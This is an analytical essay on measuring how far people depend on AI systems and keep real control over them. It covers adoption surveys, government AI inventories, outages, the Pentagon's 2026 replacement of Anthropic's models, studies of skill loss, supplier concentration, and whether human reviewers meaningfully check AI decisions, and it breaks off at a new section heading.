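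Counting workers gives higher numbers than counting firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work, and a survey of senior business leaders, which gave about 78%. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, attributes the 78% figure to counting all of a large company's workers when an executive reports that it uses AI somewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Census Bureau's employment weighting gives only 32%.

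The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption. Suppose a town has nine cafés with ten staff each and a hospital with 910. Only the hospital uses AI, and 200 of its staff work with it. The adoption rate is then 10% of firms, 20% of workers, or 91% of workers if every employee of an adopting firm counts.

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as "more than half of all businesses", but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the sample comes from Ramp's own transactions. The count also misses free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Benaich compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which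 nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

None of these counts measures how much a firm relies on AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes similar answers in Census data, where 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment from AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 94.6% two years earlier, when far fewer firms used it.

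Spending would be a better guide to how deeply AI is used, but official data on it are limited. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation asked the Census Bureau to add a question on AI spending while the Bureau was planning to drop some of its existing software questions.

Firms' plans may give some early warning of growth in AI use. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which TechInformed reported on, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In 2023, firms expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were by the second quarter of 2026.

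### Delegated and collaborative use

AI companies can observe how people divide work with the software, which these surveys mostly cannot measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of its customers' conversations. A classifier sorts each conversation into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, or augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts two patterns as automation: a single instruction, such as "translate this document", and a feedback loop, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual one.

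In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its API involved automation, compared with about 50% of uses in its chat app. An API lets a company's own software call the model, often with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the share of collaborative uses had risen slightly in both the API and the chat app.

The delegated share of conversations in a chat app can also fall because work moves to another product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* notes that coding is shifting from the chat app to the API. Suppose 50 of 100 chat conversations are delegated, and 20 of those are coding tasks. If those 20 move to the API, the delegated share in the chat app falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though nobody has started working more collaboratively.

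The June report tries to measure delegation more directly, by rating how much the model decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to the model in Claude Code, a tool that lets it work through long tasks, than in the chat products. About two thirds of the average gap came from people leaving more to the model on the same tasks. For blog posts, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Some of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. So a company can probably change how much people delegate by redesigning its product, even if neither the model nor the tasks change.

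The bigger problem is that the labels describe the form of a conversation, not how much the model influenced the outcome. The index would classify a request to translate a menu as automation because the person delegated the entire task, even though they gave up nothing important. Somebody who spends an hour discussing whether to contest a parent's will may adopt the model's opinion as their own, but the index would classify that conversation as augmentation. The index also covers only one company's customers, and that company decides what to publish.

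### What governments list

US federal agencies have to report how they use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives a 2024 figure of roughly 2,133, which would make the increase 69%.

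NASA accounts for between 22% and 28% of the federal increase in reported AI uses, depending on the baseline. It reported 425 uses, a rise that FedScoop puts at roughly 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the federal growth probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

Most of the entries describe pilots or systems that agencies have not yet deployed, and each counts as much toward the total as software that processes millions of claims. Some of the most widely used tools may have no entry of their own. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing every use. An agency whose whole staff drafts letters with a commercial chatbot might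 therefore add nothing to the total.

Other gaps come from exemptions and mistakes. GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting requirements. In an earlier review of civilian agencies, GAO recommended that fifteen add missing information to their inventories.

A more useful number is the count of "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum risk-management rules. Agencies must list each one separately, even if it is a common commercial product. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (AI Analytics, 2026) counts 445 of them, about one in eight of all uses. Agencies designated another 110 systems "Presumed High-Impact, But Not High-impact". They may have had good reasons in every case, but the designation is also an obvious way to avoid the extra rules.

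### Text, software, traffic and purchases

Another approach is to measure what AI produces rather than who uses it. If journals ask authors to disclose AI contributions, somebody could count the papers with disclosures. But a disclosure in a mathematics paper could refer to a tidied paragraph or to the central proof. Stricter journal rules would also raise the share of papers with a disclosure, even if authors worked the same way as before. The share might fall while use kept growing if AI help became too ordinary to mention.

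When writers don't disclose AI use, researchers can estimate the AI share of a body of text from its vocabulary and style. This gets harder as people edit AI drafts and start to write like AI themselves. A share of published text also gives an unread page the same weight as a front-page story. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the human share of *widely consumed* content, which is harder to compile but much closer to a measure of cultural influence.

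Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, the share of projects with some activity by AI coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. A project counts whether an agent wrote all of it or fixed one line.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers a more informative comparison from inside the company. By August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and would need the whole week if that output doubled. Anthropic is an extreme case, but the reading-time figure would be worth collecting elsewhere because it compares AI output with the time people have to check it.

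Web traffic is a poor measure of AI's reach. Companies that protect websites can estimate how many requests come from software, but search engines were sending automated visitors long before chatbots existed. Also, if somebody asks an AI assistant to compare washing machines and it opens twenty pages, the websites record twenty automated visits and no human one, even though a person started the search and will make the choice. It matters more whether that person ever sees the pages or only the assistant's summary, which a website's logs don't record.

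Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track the money that AI systems spend unsupervised. Purchases made by AI agents would be a closer measure of this than Ramp's index, which counts payments for AI. But an ordinary card record contains the account, the shop and the amount, so it looks the same whether a person picked the washing machine and told the agent to pay, the agent picked it and the person pressed "confirm", or the agent did both within a monthly limit. Only the last of these is unsupervised spending. To measure it, payment companies or shops would have to record whether the person or the agent chose the product, and agree on a definition of choosing.

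### Why more use can mean more control

The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones, an objection that applies to every figure so far. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any influence that matters, and many people would welcome the change. A commenter on the post compares this to musical instruments such as the piano, which lets composers write music that no voice could sing. Nobody thinks the piano has taken over, even though all of that music passes through a machine.

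The objection is correct, but adoption figures can still show where to look for disempowerment, since people are unlikely to lose much influence to systems that barely affect their lives. The post suggests several kinds of evidence that could help interpret these figures.

Interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector can add detail to surveys. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies, the companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. That reorganisation is one of the conditions that turn a tool into infrastructure, but a yes-or-no survey would miss it. Interviews are slow, however, and Anthropic was interviewing its own customers. Official surveys could include independent interviews, as the Department for Business, Innovation,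 Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) does in Britain.

The post also suggests asking people directly whether they feel disempowered. Anthropic's June report linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude, and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more were more likely to feel this way and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. But Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while people report learning more. Self-report works best for losses that people notice, such as a manager forcing them to accept the software's schedule, and is close to useless for agenda control.

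A third suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. In the post's example, artists are empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current image generators is more like picking from whatever comes out. The benefits office could show officials a set of claims and ask them to guess the software's decision on each one before revealing it.

If the software approves 90 claims in every 100, an official who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time, so a score of 92% shows very little understanding. A harder and better test is to ask whether the decision would change if a detail were different, such as the claimant's rent being £100 higher. Officials need to know this to correct a system, or to advise a claimant who wants to challenge it.

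Even so, people may be able to predict a system they don't control. A commuter may know exactly when the last bus leaves but have no say in the timetable. Nor does being unable to predict a system always mean losing control of it. A doctor may be unable to predict what a diagnostic program will find in a scan, which is why the program is useful. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, especially if it used to be higher, but a high score does not show that people are in control.

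The post's last proposal is to send human overseers cases that they ought to flag, to test whether they actually review what they approve. This measures the quality of oversight more than how widely AI is used, but it could be applied wherever adoption figures show that AI has become common.

The prediction test looks like the most promising of these remedies as a regular indicator, because an office could repeat it every year with similar cases. Interviews are better for finding out what to test.

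### Shallow use and narrow gates

Soifer warned that a national average can hide where a state is strong and where it is absent. Average AI adoption can hide similar variation, and in this case the exceptions may matter more than the average.

Two countries can have the same average share of decisions handled by AI even if people in one of them have less ability to avoid it. Across ten areas of life, from shopping to social security, AI could handle 14.5% of decisions in every area in the first country. In the second, it could handle 5% in nine areas and every decision about benefits, which also averages 14.5%. But nobody in the second country who needs benefits can avoid the software, and they may lose their home if their claim is refused.

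Decisions about benefits, credit and hiring are gates, meaning that people have to get through them to obtain something they need. Millions of people might use AI for an hour a week to polish emails without losing any influence worth measuring, while a single program that almost nobody knowingly uses could determine who gets a mortgage. Adoption surveys are much better at detecting the first kind of use than the second. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) gives an AI adoption rate of 33.9% for finance and insurance in spring 2026. A bank counts once in that figure whether it uses AI to write advertisements or to decide loans.

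Where software screens applicants, the useful indicators are the share of applicants it scores or ranks and the share whose case no person reads. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and interviews six people. The employer can truthfully report that a human makes every hiring decision, even though no person read 950 of the applications, or 95%. It also matters whether other organizations screen applicants with the same supplier's software, because then applying elsewhere may not help.

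The federal inventory comes closer to this than any of the business surveys. *AI in Action*, a summary of an earlier edition, counted more than 100 uses that directly supported high-impact service providers, including the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. But a list of systems doesn't show how many claimants each one affects, and for private lenders and employers there usually isn't even a list. In a follow-up post, a member of the Kulveit team asks researchers to identify important indicators that are hard to measure and work out how to account for their absence. Gatekeeping decisions, such as who gets benefits, loans or jobs, should be a high priority in that work.

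The table applies the three tests to each signal of reach.

| Signal | Can anyone observe it? | Can people game it? | Does anyone already track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that say they use AI | Yes, though many do not know | Firms have little reason to, but new wording can move it | Yes, in the US since 2023, with a break in 2025 |
| Payments for AI products | Yes, among one company's customers | Not easily, though free tools escape it | Yes, privately |
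| Delegated share of AI use | Only by the AI company | Yes, by redefining the categories | Yes, Anthropic does |
| Government AI inventories | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, by splitting or reclassifying uses | Yes, yearly in the US |
| AI share of published text | Partly, through disclosure or style | Yes, by not disclosing or by editing | No official series |
| AI share of software | Partly, in public projects | Yes, by leaving agents' work unlabelled | Yes, but mostly as activity, not share of code |
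| AI share of web traffic | Roughly | Yes, by disguising software as people | Yes, privately |
| Purchases chosen by AI agents | Rarely, since payment records omit who chose | Yes, by adding a "confirm" button | No official series |
| Share of people at a gate whose case no person reads | Yes, if the institution opens its logs | Yes, by having someone open each file briefly | Hardly anywhere |

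## Whether people could stop, switch or do without AI

Few organisations find out how much they depend on an AI system until they lose it. They could then judge their dependence by how long it takes to restore the function, how much people lose in the meantime, and whether anyone who can do the work is still around.

Suppose the benefits office decides 400 claims a day and suddenly loses its software. The forty officials decide 100 claims on the first day and steadily get back to 400 over 60 working days. They fall short by an average of 150 claims a day, so 9,000 people get their decisions late.

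If a rival sells similar software, the office only has to switch products, but if every such product is unavailable or unacceptable, its officials have to work without AI. An office might be able to switch in a fortnight but be unable to work without AI, so the two abilities need separate measurements.

An office can become more dependent on AI software while its service improves. Suppose forty officials can decide a claim by hand, a fifth of them leave each year, and their replacements learn the work only with the software. About 13 of the forty remain after five years and about four after ten. The office still decides claims on time, so its performance figures don't show the loss. Reliable software makes this worse in one respect, because officials don't get the practice they would if it crashed every month.

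### Outages as natural experiments

An outage is an unplanned experiment in which many users lose a system at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up. American Airlines was hit by the same update but recovered far sooner. A supplier's downtime record is therefore a poor guide to how long its customers will be disrupted.

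Amazon's cloud failure of 20 October 2025 lasted about 15 hours. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left the address record for an important database blank. The fault was in a single region in Virginia, but it disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and the AI search engine Perplexity.

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT worked badly for more than ten hours. OpenAI reported that about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of API requests failed at the peak. These figures do not show what users were unable to do during the disruption.

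*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. But Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT rather than learned to work without it. In a later paper with over 36,000 programmers, the same two economists found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. I would put little weight on the 50% figure, and programmers used AI for far less of their work in 2023 than they do now.

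Outages can also reveal unrecorded dependence on AI, without users having to report it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, particularly in companies with recent news.

Most outages are too short to test whether people could do without an AI system, because people can wait for it to return. An official can put off a letter until the afternoon with little loss, but not for six months. Short outages can also exaggerate dependence, because people have had no time to adapt.

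### The attempt to remove Claude

The US government's attempt to remove Anthropic's models in 2026 is a better test of switching. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phaseout. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk soon afterwards.

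At that point, Claude was the only model from an AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using it in the war on Iran, mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but on 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

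Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests", but there seems to be no public count of how many Davies approved. The phaseout was itself a large exception, and Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was calling its products a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying them for up to six months.

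Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software built around it on secure military networks, and that any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even getting Microsoft Office installed there takes many months. Apart from these steps, installing a different model was "simple", according to a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on those networks. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

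Users also had to unlearn habits. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. An office could complete this kind of switch on schedule and still make more errors for a while.

Some contractors did not know whether they depended on Anthropic. Software companies build on one another's products, so a customer may not know which model a program uses. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August, five months after the ban, just to find and report every use.

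Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. He told reporters that Maven, the Palantir system that military staff use for targeting and intelligence, had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among those now in use. Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, and neither gave figures comparing speed or errors before and after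 it.

The removal may not be final. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, report that officials at some agencies outside the military wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model in June, after the White House's wider ban had run into legal trouble, but had no guidance on whether they could use it.

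The switch took 214 days from Hegseth's announcement to the final deadline. This is useful evidence about switching, but conditions were favourable because the Pentagon is a rich customer, several rivals wanted its business, and Anthropic kept the service running in the meantime. If it had cut off access in February, the military would have had to fill the gap during a war.

The case also gives almost no information about doing without AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours to four. Switching from Claude to another company's model does not bring back the 50 planners, and the Pentagon may depend on AI in general as much as before.

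### Skills that people stop using

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others.

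Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the result.

The study usefully measures what people can do when the software is off. But it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and it did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate *with* AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' unaided rate before the centres introduced AI. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so something else, such as the mix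 of patients, may have changed at the same time. The study also ended too early to show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

Some skills decay faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising instrument failures. If office work is similar, officials without software might still write a competent letter but be slower to notice that a claim makes no sense.

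People who start out using AI for a task may never learn to do it themselves. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% worse than students who had practised without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so a designer can reduce dependence without withdrawing the tool.

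This evidence covers a few professions over short periods, and none of it shows that any institution has permanently lost a skill. The easiest way to watch for such a loss might be to count the people who have done a task unaided in the past year. Training records show who qualified, but someone who qualified in 2019 and has relied on software since may no longer be able to do the work.

### Three suppliers on one cloud

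Switching requires somewhere to switch to. Competition authorities measure concentration among suppliers with the Herfindahl index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares. If three AI companies have 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

A market with a single supplier would score 100², or 10,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 here.

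If all three companies run their models on the same cloud, one cloud supplier has 100% and the index for clouds is 10,000. If the companies with 50% and 20% share a cloud and the third uses another, the index is 70² + 30² = 5,800. A customer who pays for all three models as a precaution is protected against the failure of one AI company, but an outage like Amazon's could still take down two of the models or all three. The calculation therefore has to cover each layer separately, including models, clouds and chips.

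A market-wide index can also miss how much each customer depends on a single company. If ten agencies each rely entirely on a different AI company of equal size, the market's index is only 1,000, but each agency's own index is 10,000. The Pentagon was in this position in early 2026, when it could choose from several capable AI companies but had only one on its classified networks.

Software that makes models interchangeable reduces dependence on any one model, but it can shift that dependence to the software's supplier. Maven's users can pick from several models, and Sankar said the ability to switch has driven Palantir's commercial growth. Removing Palantir from the Pentagon would probably now be much harder than removing any one model, though nobody has tried.

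Financial regulators already collect much of the information needed to find such weak points. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, firms record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan, whether they could take the work back in-house and what would happen if the service stopped. They also list important subcontractors, information that the Pentagon's contractors had to search for.

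In November 2025, the European authorities used these registers to name 19 critical technology suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. If a bank uses an AI model through Microsoft's cloud, its use of the cloud might therefore be easy to find in the data, but not its dependence on the model.

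Since January 2025, Britain's financial regulators have had rules for "critical third parties", under which designated suppliers must report serious incidents and test their resilience. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, but it had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. Financial firms already have to tell regulators about important outsourcing, and in December 2024 the regulators proposed collecting a standard register of firms' important suppliers. Firms must also set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest disruption they could accept before it caused intolerable harm.

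These registers come closer to measuring dependence than anything that exists for AI in government or most other industries. Their weakness is that firms rate themselves. A bank can tick "easily substitutable" without having tried a substitute. It also has some reason to do so, since the other answers invite questions.

### Switching it off on purpose

Planned drills can test whether an office could stop using its AI or switch to another product. The benefits office could turn its software off for a day, count how many claims officials decide, and have a second team check the decisions for accuracy. It could run a separate drill with a rival's product to test switching. Using copies of old claims would avoid making real claimants wait.

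A one-day test without AI could miss some problems, because officials can work late for a day and a backlog that looks manageable at first may be impossible to clear by the end of the month. The office could also skew the result by choosing a quiet week and rostering the four people who remember the old system. An outside auditor could prevent much of this by picking the date and the staff at random.

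It may be better to have everyone work unaided on a small share of cases all year. If each of the forty officials decided 20 randomly chosen claims a year without the software, the office would have 800 unaided decisions annually. If the share of these claims in which officials correctly found a problem fell from 28% one year to 22% the next, the office would have about an 80% chance of detecting the fall, or less if results varied a lot between officials. Random selection would also avoid one of the main doubts about the colonoscopy study, because the easy claims would not all go to the same group. The officials would get regular practice, so the measurement itself would reduce the loss of skill.

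Aviation offers a precedent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, after finding that errors in manual flying had increased. Financial firms in Britain and the EU already have to test how they would cope with serious disruption. Extending those tests from the failure of a supplier's system to the loss of all AI models would be a fairly small change to the rules, but it could be expensive for a bank that has already let go of the staff who could do the work without AI.

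| Signal | Can anyone observe it? | Can people game it? | Does anyone already track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of outages | Yes, for large services | Partly, because suppliers decide what counts as degraded service | Yes, suppliers and monitoring websites do |
| What users lose in an outage | Sometimes, where their output is public | Not easily, because outages come without warning | Only in occasional studies |
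| Time taken to switch supplier | Yes, after a forced switch | Yes, by declaring the switch complete early | Rarely |
| Unaided performance | Yes, with regular samples | Yes, by choosing easy cases or strong staff | Hardly anywhere outside research |
| Supplier concentration | Yes for direct suppliers, with difficulty for theirs | Yes, by spreading contracts over suppliers that share a cloud | Partly, in EU finance |
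| Firms' own ratings of how replaceable a supplier is | Yes, by regulators | Yes, easily | Yes, in EU finance since 2025 |
| Results of fallback drills | Yes, if the institution shares them | Yes, unless an outsider picks the date and staff | Partly, in finance, though seldom for AI |

Of these measures, how well people perform without AI seems the most useful for tracking gradual disempowerment, and the register ratings are the easiest to extend to other industries. Offices that still have experienced staff should measure their performance without AI now, to have a baseline for later comparison.

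### Whether harmless dependence is worth measuring

Someone could accept all of this and still object that depending on AI, like depending on electricity, does no harm while people keep control. Few engineers regret that they can no longer use a slide rule. If the software in the benefits office hardly ever fails and ministers can easily change what it does, keeping forty people practised at the work might waste public money.

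The objection is mostly right about the money and time that leaving would take, since an office that can change its software to suit a new policy rarely needs to abandon it. But the ability to leave also affects whether a supplier will agree to changes. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because it had another supplier available, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours after Anthropic was blacklisted. Without an alternative, the Pentagon would have had to accept the terms or lose the service. The public may not have benefited from the Pentagon's stronger position, since the disputed terms were limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

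The objection works less well for lost skill. To redirect a system, people have to notice when it goes wrong, and officials who can no longer judge a claim may not notice. A minister could then still order changes, but nobody in the office could tell the minister which ones to order. To prevent this, the office might need only eight or ten officials, rather than forty, who regularly work unaided and have enough time to compare their own decisions with the software's.

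## Whether the person who signs still decides

An official who can judge a claim well may still have only nominal control over it, because the outcome may be the same without their judgement.

Infrastructure tends to make control nominal because most of its influence on a decision comes before the person acts. Suppose the software in the benefits office picks 30 of the day's 400 claims to investigate, so nobody considers investigating the other 370. It also ranks the 30, and the ones at the bottom get whatever time is left. For each claim it shows a summary that includes the facts behind the score but may omit others. It also drafts the letter, so agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the full file and writing a new letter. An honest and alert official could work like this for a year and change almost nothing the software proposes.

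Choosing which claims people see is agenda control, like the hospital's shortlist. The summary and the draft are different because an official with enough time and effort can look past them. Boudreaux told RAND that he lays out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each override 40 of its decisions, so both have an override rate of 4%. One overrides only wrong decisions and catches 40 errors. The other overrides decisions at random and catches about 2 errors, since one decision in twenty is wrong.

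Now suppose the supplier improves the software, and only 10 of the next 1,000 decisions are wrong. The careful reviewer still catches 80% of the errors, or 8, so their override rate falls to 0.8%. The random reviewer still rejects 40, so their rate stays at 4%. A manager who treated a falling override rate as a warning would investigate the careful reviewer instead of the random one.

The arithmetic behind this is

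*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *o* is the override rate, *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer has a *d* of 80% and an *f* of zero. For the random reviewer, both are 4%. If *d* and *f* are equal, the reviewer adds no judgement and a lottery would do as well, whatever the override rate. An office that logs only *o* cannot work out the rest.

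*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. Reading cases helps when there is a right answer. Many official decisions involve discretion, and for those it is more useful to compare the final decision with what the official would have decided before seeing the draft.

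### What doctors did with wrong advice

Researchers can make that comparison by asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

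With the assistant's help, the doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But this overall gain is a poor measure of how well they resisted bad advice. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of those cases (64.6%).

How well doctors resisted wrong advice depended heavily on the evidence that came with it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Apparent support also made doctors more willing to accept correct advice, so ignoring the citations would not have been a good strategy either.

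These last groups are small. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were confusing. Better evidence that bad advice causes errors comes from a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes. In that experiment, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

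Other results look much more reassuring, but a low overall rate of harm may mean that people resist bad advice or that they seldom receive any. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 32 observations, or 0.6%, became less accurate after pathologists saw AI advice. Only 12, or 0.2% of the total, met its strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Both percentages are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. By the same method, the dermatologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 3.1% of their decisions, even though they did so in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted their right answer.

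The dermatologists also had the advantage of forming their own view first, whereas officials in the benefits office see the software's draft before forming theirs. The office could copy the experiment by hiding the draft on a random tenth of claims until the official has recorded a decision. If officials then nearly always switched to the software's answer, even when a second team judged the official's original answer better, their control over the other claims would probably be nominal too.

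### What people let agents do

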